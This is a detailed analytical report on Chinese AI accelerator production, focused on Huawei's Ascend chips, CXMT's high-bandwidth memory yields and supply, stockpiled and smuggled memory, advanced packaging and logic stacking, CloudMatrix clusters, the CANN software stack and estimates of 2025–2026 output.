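| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

Testing before stacking removes the dies that were already bad, but not the ones that crack or bond badly afterwards.

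China can get the machines for these steps more easily than it can get scanners. According to Epoch AI, American controls barely cover the grinders, saws and temporary bonders. They cover Lam Research's machines for etching the vias, but not Tokyo Electron's. Patel and colleagues add that the controls block the best stacking machines, made by Hanmi in South Korea, but that older ones can do the job more slowly without raising costs much. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to join Huawei on the Entity List, though it had not been listed when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025. Packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity for vias and stacking, so listing CXMT alone would leave part of the work unaffected.

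### Why long conversations need more bandwidth

When a chip serves many users at once, each read of the model's parameters serves all of them. But the chip also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, is specific to each conversation, so the chip has to read it separately for each user.

Suppose a chip holds 60 GB of parameters and serves 20 users, each with a 3 GB cache. It has to read 120 GB to generate one token for each user. The 950DT, with 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, would give each user about 33 tokens a second, and the 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes a second, about 13. If the conversations were a tenth as long, those speeds would rise to about 61 and 24. Long documents and AI agents that work for hours therefore make bandwidth scarcer, even on a busy server.

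Bandwidth matters for training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Patel and colleagues point out that most of the computing goes into generating the attempts.

### The 13 million stacks

Chinese companies could buy HBM abroad until the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks bought, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. The press had been reporting for months that export controls were coming. Washington announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

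A 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million of them, or 1.3 million if a fifth of packages fail. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it lasted into 2026, on the following reckoning:

- Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
- By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Allowing for failed packages, these used 7.6 million stacks.
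- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The estimate of leftover memory depends heavily on the first assumption, Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei received 70 percent, only enough for about 150,000 chips was left, and if it received 90 percent, enough for about 410,000. Either way, Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. The leftover memory is mostly HBM2E, two generations older than HBM3E, in 16 GB stacks. The 950DT needs larger and faster stacks, so Huawei can only use the old ones to make more 910Cs.

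### CXMT's first HBM3E

The replacement has to come mainly from CXMT. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in late August 2026 that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities and that Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing it. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months because its customers were so short of memory.

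It seems to have kept to that schedule. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40 percent and was aiming for 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027 (林, 2026, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*). Two days earlier, the Japanese broker Nomura had put the yield after final testing at about 25 percent. Both figures could be right if Morgan Stanley measured yield before final testing, but this can't be confirmed from the published accounts.

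*国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (快科技, 2026) calls CXMT's 40 percent HBM3E yield a good start, because Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly managed only 10 to 20 percent when they began making HBM3E in 2024. That comparison is shaky because neither Samsung nor SK Hynix publishes its yields (장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*).

Epoch AI thinks CXMT is probably making eight-layer stacks. If so, a yield of 40 percent means that about 89 percent of layers come out right, compared with 96 percent at a yield of 70 percent. At the same 89 percent per layer, CXMT's yield for twelve-layer stacks would be about 25 percent. This may be why Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 GB. Both versions have four stacks and the same bandwidth, so the smaller one probably has eight layers per stack and the larger one twelve.

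Speed is also a problem. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte a second from each of its four stacks. Standard HBM3 delivers 0.82, which would give the chip 3.3 terabytes a second instead of 4. The 950DT's successor, the 960DT, looks even harder to supply. Its 288 GB and 9.6 terabytes a second are exactly what eight twelve-layer stacks would provide at HBM3E's full speed. Huawei hasn't said how many stacks it uses, but if that is the design, CXMT's current product has too few layers and is too slow.

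Huawei may not depend on CXMT's HBM3E. The website 快科技 suggests that this memory follows the industry standard so that CXMT can supply several customers, while Huawei has designed its own version for Ascend chips. The site is guessing, partly from a Huawei conference paper, and Huawei would still need a manufacturer to make the DRAM for a custom design.

The leading companies have meanwhile moved to newer generations of memory. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February 2026, and by the end of June more than 70 percent of its next product, HBM4E, was passing reliability tests (许, in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*).

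### How many stacks can China make?

CXMT has plenty of wafers. Nomura puts its total capacity at about 350,000 a month at the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier, and the company had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter. Very little of that capacity makes HBM yet. The following projections are from SemiAnalysis, as Epoch AI reports them:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month | Share of its DRAM capacity |
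|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | about 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

The 2025 share is calculated from Nomura's capacity figure. With each wafer it moves to HBM, CXMT also gives up sales of ordinary memory, which it could make with far fewer losses. It could sell that memory easily, because Morgan Stanley estimates that the world's DRAM supply is 17 percent short of demand in 2026.

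In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate. It expected CXMT and XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, to supply memory for about 240,000 950DTs. With four stacks per chip and a fifth of packages failing, that takes 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, so the two companies would make about 1.55 million stacks in total. Those stacks hold 24 GB each, so their combined memory would be slightly more than that of 2 million of the 16 GB stacks used in the 910C.

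Even 1.55 million now looks high, because Epoch AI made its estimate before the autumn reports. The estimate assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator, so if CXMT reached volume production only in November, much of the memory it starts in 2026 will end up in accelerators in 2027. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) plant for stacking and packaging HBM in Shanghai has also been delayed from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year.

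Morgan Stanley expects enough Chinese HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 accelerators, less than a fifth of the number it expects China to ship. With four stacks each and the same packaging losses, those accelerators would need 4 million stacks. SemiAnalysis's wafer figures imply more than twice as many. If a wafer holds about 500 memory dies, it yields 62 eight-layer stacks, of which 25 work at a 40 percent yield. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make about 9 million good stacks in a year. Morgan Stanley may be assuming fewer wafers or more memory per accelerator. I lean towards Morgan Stanley's lower figure for now, because CXMT has only just started production and its packaging plant is late.

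Projections for 2028 are much larger. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei will have about 270 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM available that year, compared with 208 million in the entire foreign stockpile. Epoch AI calculates that ten times Huawei's 2028 domestic supply would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and expects two other Chinese DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, to add meaningful amounts by 2030.

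### Accelerators without HBM

Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese HBM has held up reasonably well, but they were too quick to dismiss slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei set out to make about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, and these probably contain no true HBM.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, and developed both with CXMT. Epoch AI has three reasons to think HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, than to HBM. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making hardly any HBM. The chip has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. And in a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs very short wires. Epoch AI also says CXMT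 may have designed a non-standard memory for Huawei that falls between the two.

Phone memory (LPDDR) is a good substitute for HBM in China because CXMT already makes it well. *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the company's LPDDR6, the newest generation, was among the first to appear in a flagship phone. China Daily is a state newspaper, but this claim is easier to check than one about yield because the phone is on sale. LPDDR also avoids most of the difficulty of making HBM because it doesn't need a tall stack of dies joined by vias.

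The 950PR's slower memory is a disadvantage mainly when generating text, especially in long conversations. It therefore also slows reinforcement learning, which requires models to generate text. Operators can use 950PRs to process prompts and send the resulting caches to 950DTs, which generate the answers. This works best when the ratio of 950PRs to 950DTs suits the mix of prompt processing and text generation. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make more than two 950PRs for every 950DT in 2026, so customers who mostly need text generation will have to use some 950PRs for it, at 40 percent of the 950DT's speed.

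Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same bandwidth and 4-bit computing rate as the 950PR, and Epoch AI thinks American AI companies may be using it to process prompts. Huawei also seems to see low-bandwidth memory as more than a stopgap. Epoch AI saw no sign of such memory in the company's plans up to 2029, but Huawei's September 2026 roadmap includes the 960PR, which has a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth.

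### CoAsia and Faraday

The other way to get more HBM is to buy it abroad despite the controls. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chip designers increasingly buy it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. CXMT's HBM3E will probably also cost more than foreign HBM3E does at the official price, but it doesn't have to compete with that price in China. Higher memory costs have already raised accelerator prices. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, had raised theirs by 20 to 50 percent.

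In the best-known allegation, Patel and colleagues say that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, which Epoch AI describes as Samsung distributors, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove and reuse the memory. Because the companies' revenues later returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in early 2025, though other channels may exist.

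Epoch AI also uses those revenues, which both companies publish monthly, to estimate how much HBM reached China. It treats everything above a normal level as smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80 percent to Huawei. That gives Huawei enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Working backwards, this implies roughly $450 million of unexplained revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

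Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says it should be read as a scenario. The assumed memory price alone could change the estimate severalfold. If buyers paid $45 per gigabyte, which would fit Reuters' account, the 2025 revenue would pay for the HBM in only 50,000 910Cs. The 2026 figure is less reliable than the 2025 one, because memory prices rose steeply during the shortage and would have lifted a distributor's sales even without any smuggling. The method could also undercount, because it misses any HBM that reached China through other companies.

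## Packaging, large clusters and software: making up for weaker chips

Huawei can't soon obtain a denser process than SMIC's or much more high-bandwidth memory, so it is trying to get more performance from the chips it can make. It plans to put more silicon into each package, connect more accelerators through one fast network and improve the software so that they spend less time idle.

### More silicon in each package

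The Ascend 960DT should do twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 950 on the same N+3 process. Unless Huawei has greatly improved the circuit design or the clock speed, the chip will need about twice as much logic silicon, or 1,600 mm² instead of 800. On the roadmap that Epoch AI analysed, the 970 was to be four times as fast as the 950. Its N+4 process fits only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so on the same reasoning it would need about 2,700 mm². At the slightly lower 8-bit rate that Huawei announced in September 2026, it would need about 2,400 mm². Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's near-term plan depends mainly on packaging.

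Huawei could reach 1,600 mm² of silicon with two 800 mm² dies or four 400 mm² dies. At the defect density used earlier, about 12 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones, so using four small dies would waste less silicon. But packages with more parts are more likely to fail during assembly. If 80 percent of packages with two dies and four memory stacks survive assembly, and every part carries the same risk, only 64 percent of packages with twice as many parts would survive, and each failure would waste twice as much memory.

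China's main packaging firms, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have long experience assembling chips, but TSMC's packages are also getting larger. According to Epoch AI, the biggest will go from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### Stacking logic on logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Designers split a circuit between two dies, so a signal that would have crossed hundreds of micrometres of one die travels only a few micrometres to the other.

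The solder bumps in HBM are too large and too far apart for this, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding. The factory polishes two wafers flat, lines them up face to face, presses them together and heats them. The oxide on the two surfaces fuses, and the copper pads set into it expand until they join.

The spacing of the pads largely determines how useful the technique is. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, Huawei's Tingbo He (2026) puts the spacing at about 10 micrometres in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips and 1.5 micrometres in Huawei's 2026 phone processor. The Huawei chip therefore has room for about 44 times as many connections in the same area. The top wires of a typical logic chip are even closer together, at 0.72 micrometres. When the pads are further apart than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach a pad, which adds back some of the wiring that folding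 removes. Huawei expects to reduce the pad spacing to 0.72 micrometres within three years.

The first chip to use LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a folding phone on 7 September 2026 (Li, Ma and Chu, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance*). Huawei says transistor density rose 54 percent, from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. The higher figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Two full layers at the earlier density would have given 310 million, so the second layer adds only about half a layer's worth of transistors. Huawei also seems to count transistors more generously than outside analysts do, so its figures are more useful for comparing its own chips with each other than with TSMC's.

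In Huawei's measurements, the new chip's AI block uses 66 percent less power than its predecessor's for the same work. The graphics block saves 58 percent and the main processor core 41 percent. Most of the AI block's saving comes from a lower voltage. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts would by itself save 58 percent. Tingbo He attributes the savings partly to shorter wires, but in the AI block the wires and all other changes together reduce the remaining power by only about a fifth. Huawei could lower the voltage because the block now has four large cores instead of one large and two small, so each can run more slowly. A flat chip with as many cores could have saved much of the same power, but it would have been bigger.

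Huawei may also have stacked less logic than its description implies. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, reports a teardown that found mostly cache and input/output circuits on the lower die. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens the design to the extra layer of memory that AMD puts on some processors. Memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better, so it is much easier to stack.

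### Why the Ascend has to wait until 2030

Heat is a bigger problem in an accelerator than in a phone. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds. In a folded chip, heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Huawei's results show that folding doesn't always make a chip cooler. In the block that processes signals such as sound, power fell by 25 percent but area fell by 40 percent, so each square millimetre produced 24 percent more heat. The AI, graphics and processor blocks also exceeded the old chip's power density when Huawei ran them at full speed. Data centre operators try to keep accelerators busy nearly all the time, so an Ascend would have less time to cool down than a phone chip.

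Yield is the other obstacle, since a stack works only if both dies do. If 70 percent of phone dies work, 49 percent of two-die stacks will. At the same defect density, about 12 percent of stacks would work with dies the size of the Ascend 950's, and just over 1 percent with 800 mm² dies. These figures exclude bonding failures.

Testing the dies first would avoid most of this loss, but the factory would then have to place the good ones individually. Tingbo He notes that such placement is still accurate only to about a micrometre, which is too coarse for the connections Huawei wants. Huawei therefore bonds whole wafers, which it can align more precisely, but this means that some good dies are bonded to defective ones.

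Export controls are less of an obstacle here than in lithography. According to Epoch AI, they don't cover wafer bonders from Austria's EV Group, polishing machines, or the Dutch company Besi's machines for placing single dies. China provided about 27 percent of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. The controls do cover the machines that fill vertical holes with copper. Huawei will depend more on those machines when it adds a third layer, because signals will then have to pass through the silicon of the middle layer.

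Stacking logic also makes it harder to supply a chip with data. Connections to memory run along the edges of the logic die, so a second layer doubles the arithmetic capacity without adding room for these connections. Huawei's eventual solution is to bond memory directly above or below the logic, where the connections can cover the whole surface.

Huawei plans to fold three more generations of phone chips before it folds the Ascend 990 in 2030, a date that TrendForce also reports. Nvidia will probably stack logic in its AI chips before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to stack two layers of 1.6 nm-class logic in 2028, with a combined density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against 137 million for that year's unfolded Ascend 970. Huawei's target for its phone chips in 2031 is 400 million.

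### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoD

Huawei is more competitive in networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 ordinary processors through a non-blocking network, which lets all the accelerators send data at full speed at once, regardless of which accelerators they are sending to.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, explains how the system works. It has 48 servers with eight accelerators each. Every server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second layer of switches in separate racks. The links out of a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so traffic doesn't have to queue to leave.

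The design also limits the system to 48 servers, because each second-layer switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server. A larger non-blocking network built from the same switches would need another full layer of them and many more optical links, which cost money, draw power and sometimes fail.

Huawei accepted a network that can block for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, an 8,192-accelerator system that was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Each rack holds 64 accelerators, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and a further layer of switches connects eight groups. Each accelerator can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but traffic to distant accelerators has to share links, so it can slow down when many send at once. For example, if the links out of a rack could carry 16 terabytes a second and all 64 accelerators sent data to other racks at once, each would get 0.25 terabytes a second. The real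 figure is unknown because Huawei doesn't publish how much data can pass between the two halves of the system.

| System | Accelerators | Link per accelerator, one way (TB/s) | 8-bit arithmetic on paper (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | 324 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | 1,260 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | about 580 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | up to 1.0 | 8,192 |

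The last column multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate. CloudMatrix's figure is for 8-bit integers because the 910C doesn't support FP8. On paper, a SuperPoD equals about 25 Blackwell racks but needs 4.5 times as many chips.

Nvidia's racks are also non-blocking, but a Blackwell GPU's bandwidth drops from 0.9 terabytes a second to 0.1 when it sends data to another rack. For a job that needs several hundred chips, CloudMatrix's links are therefore about four times as fast as Nvidia's links between racks.

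Mixture-of-experts models gain most from large clusters. They contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips so that each chip stores and reads less, but the tokens then have to travel to the right experts and back.

According to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each gigabyte a second of bandwidth between chips is enough for communication to keep up with 6.1 trillion operations a second of arithmetic in the company's largest model. An Ascend 950 working at its full 8-bit rate would need about 0.16 terabytes a second, a sixth of what it can send, so even a fairly congested SuperPoD might cope. A Blackwell GPU would need 0.73 terabytes a second, which is available within its rack but not between racks. This rule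 leaves out delays, which matter because many of the messages are small.

Huawei's tests support the case for large systems. Zuo and colleagues spread a model's experts over 256 processors and found that CloudMatrix took 152 microseconds to send tokens out and 149 to collect the results. Published figures for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, were 194 and 360 microseconds. But the H800s were in small servers joined by an ordinary data-centre network, so the comparison is weak evidence of how CloudMatrix would perform against Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

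The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's largest V4 model on CloudMatrix. Before optimization, communication took 52 percent of the time the chips spent running programs. Traffic to and from experts accounted for less than 8 of those percentage points, and most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing data from one stage of the model to the next.

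Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. If each Ascend 950 drew 500 watts, the accelerators in one SuperPoD would use about 4 megawatts, not counting its other processors, switches, optical links and cooling. A system with more chips has more parts that can fail, and Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-GPU racks.

### What CANN has to do

A developer usually describes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations like multiplying two matrices. CANN turns each operation into a kernel, a small program for the Ascend's cores. It also decides where to keep data, merges operations to avoid moving data back and forth, and manages communication between chips. CUDA does the same for Nvidia's GPUs, but it has many more ready-made kernels, and many more people know how to write new ones.

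Common operations already have fast kernels on the Ascend. Zuo and colleagues measured 8-bit matrix multiplication at 77 to 83 percent of the chip's peak rate. New kinds of model are harder to run efficiently. DeepSeek-V4 reduces computation by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, which the chip has to gather from scattered places in memory. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the kernels for this took about a quarter of the computing time, although the vector units they used were busy only about 10 percent of the time. The Ascend 950's SIMT mode and smaller memory reads should help here, but the published tests used older chips.

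### Running models on Ascend

Huawei's best published results come close to the H100's. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix and processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second per 910C accelerator, compared with 6,288 in published results for the H100. They generated 1,943 tokens a second per accelerator, compared with 2,172 for the H100. Both speeds are about 90 percent of the H100's, though the 910C's rated 8-bit throughput is only 76 percent as high.

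The comparison has weaknesses. Huawei's engineers tuned one model for their own system and compared the result with other teams' published figures, which were based on different numbers of users per chip. Both text-generation tests also relied on the assumption that 70 percent of the tokens the model guessed ahead would be right. DeepSeek's researchers, who had less reason to overstate the 910C's performance, put its relative performance much lower, at 60 percent.

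Zuo and colleagues also describe moving existing programs to the Ascend as "almost friction-free", but *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports difficulties. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Getting them to work took twelve changes to the Ascend software's source code. One bug corrupted the model's output without causing a crash, and another appeared only when the first real request arrived.

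Even then, the chips sometimes failed under load with memory errors that Yu could not trace. A separate program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. One of the two services worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream slowed to roughly a fifth of its former speed. Yu also switched off several features meant to speed up the models because they gave wrong results or made the service unstable.

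Both models eventually worked correctly, and Yu considers the hardware capable. The study covers one server and one version of the software, and its models were unusually demanding. Huawei's figures show what its own engineers can achieve with a model they have had time to tune, while Yu's experience is probably closer to what a small outside team should expect with a new model.

DeepSeek has more resources for this work. It tested its method for overlapping communication with arithmetic on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reports that the method made ordinary text generation 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. But the code it released is for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so Huawei's customers can't use it directly.

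### Training models on Ascend

Training is more demanding than serving a model. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and one failure can stop them all, whereas a failure during serving may mean that users have to repeat a request. Training also needs a second set of kernels, which work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips as well. The V4 technical report describes the training kernels in terms of the processor blocks in Nvidia's GPUs and explains how DeepSeek checked kernels bit for bit against CUDA versions. This evidence is indirect, but the report's mention of Ascend is about running the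 model, not training it.

The Shenzhen institute has since shown that CloudMatrix can at least handle further training of a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With the standard open-source set-up, the training used only 11.7 percent of the chips' peak computing power. The team raised this to 34.2 percent by changing how it divided the model between chips, moving some tasks to ordinary processors and rewriting important kernels. At those rates, a full CloudMatrix rated at 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic would deliver about 35 PFLOPS before tuning and 103 after it. Training such a model from scratch takes far more computing and a much longer run, so this result doesn't show that Huawei has solved the problems DeepSeek met.

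A nearly threefold gain on the same chips is larger than anything SMIC can offer with its next process. Some of the gain came from an AI agent the team built to optimise Ascend kernels. As such agents improve, a shortage of experienced Ascend programmers may matter less. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers who are short of chips could help improve it by finding its bottlenecks, as American developers did for CUDA. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

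### How much of the gap do these methods recover?

Huawei's roadmap figures for the 960 and 970 already include larger packages, so larger packages can't narrow the gap further than the roadmap shows. LogicFolding adds nothing to the Ascend before 2030. Clusters let developers run larger jobs but don't create more computing power. Epoch AI expects about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which would fill 39 SuperPoDs and leave Huawei few chips for anyone else.

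The performance gap also depends on how fully the chips are used. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does 4.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950. In Huawei's own tests, the 910C got about 18 percent more output than the H100 from each unit of 8-bit arithmetic. If the newer chips followed the same pattern, the gap would shrink to 3.8 times. But DeepSeek's figure for the 910C is about a quarter below what the chip's 16-bit specifications imply, and the same shortfall would widen the gap to 5.9 times. Neither result involves the newer chips, but the upper end of the range seems more likely because Nvidia's large racks could give the B300 an advantage that the H100 didn't have.

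A better estimate would require running the same model on a SuperPoD and on Nvidia's racks, with both sides free to tune their software. Serving tests should compare how many tokens each chip produces per second and per kilowatt-hour at the same response speed. Training tests should compare how long a complete run takes on a given number of chips, including interruptions.

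## How many accelerators China makes and what limits the number

Huawei probably shipped about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, four times as many as the US government had expected from all of China. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for 2026, but about a third of those contain foreign high-bandwidth memory, so China could not yet make that many from its own parts.

### Counting the chips of 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. According to McGuire, people familiar with Huawei's plans estimated the company's output at 300,000 to 400,000. In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called 200,000 far too low and forecast 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

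Data published after the year ended support the higher figures. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The three counts may share some sources, since few people know the real number, but Huawei's memory stockpile also supports the higher figures. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 200,000 910Cs would have used only 2 million of the roughly 10 million foreign memory stacks that Huawei had obtained, and the company had little apparent reason to leave most of the rest in storage while customers waited.

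Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A 910C can contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. If the Commerce Department meant only chips with SMIC dies, its figure of 200,000 could be consistent with a total of 800,000.

Dies are also easy to confuse with finished chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per package, that would make at most 800,000 accelerators. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* adds that the projections included dies already in Huawei's inventory, so they don't show how many SMIC would make. Bloomberg's figures imply about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's 653,000. Counting dies can't explain that difference, because SemiAnalysis's higher figure seems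 to count packages.

Huawei could have shipped more accelerators if it had had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that a shortage of HBM would keep Huawei from finishing all of them. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators in 2025, but that figure may really be for 2026, because Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for that year in their September report.

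Huawei made only about half of China's accelerators by number. IDC counted 1.65 million from Chinese companies in 2025, including 265,000 from Alibaba's T-Head and 116,000 each from Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. For Huawei to supply 80 percent of the computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, its average chip would need to be about four times as powerful as its rivals'. McGuire puts Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80 percent of the power of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. By that estimate, Huawei's 910C is about three times as powerful as the Siyuan 590. If the other companies' chips were similar to Cambricon's, Huawei's share would be at most about 75 percent.

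ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reports a much higher estimate of 4 million domestic chips in 2025 and 5 million in 2026, which it attributes to an expert on a Deutsche Bank call. The expert was probably counting all accelerators sold in China, since IDC also put that total at about 4 million for 2025, including Nvidia and AMD chips, and the expert put the domestic share at around 40 percent. That share would make about 1.6 million of the 2025 chips Chinese.

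### What the 2026 estimate consists of

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the number of accelerators each source of memory could support. The last column uses Epoch's conversion rates of about 0.5 H100e per 950 and 0.79 per 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, probably similar to phone memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
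| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

The total is just under 4 percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

The 34 percent of units that use foreign memory provide 43 percent of the computing power, because the older 910C has a higher rated performance than the 950. Without that memory, Huawei would make 990,000 accelerators, equivalent to 500,000 H100s or about 2 percent of Nvidia's output. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM would equal half a percent of Nvidia's output. Some of the 910Cs probably also use the last of the dies that TSMC made for Huawei.

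Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is limited confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a Huawei plan. According to RTHK (2026), two insiders said in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, with mass production starting in April and full-scale shipments only in the second half. If nearly all of them shipped in those six months, Huawei would have to average about 125,000 a month, compared with fewer than 70,000 Ascends of all kinds a month in 2025.

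The 950DTs are even less certain. CXMT started mass-producing HBM3E so late in the year that many of the 240,000 with Chinese HBM may be delayed until 2027. If all 240,000 were delayed, the 2026 total would be 1.26 million units, or 760,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3.3 percent of Nvidia's total.

Huawei's projected revenue also suggests a lower number. Aigazine puts the company's projected accelerator sales for 2026 at about $12 billion, an average of $8,000 for each of 1.5 million units. At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 each, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion. That would leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, which seems very cheap for a 910C. Huawei may be making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, or it may not be paid for many of them until 2027.

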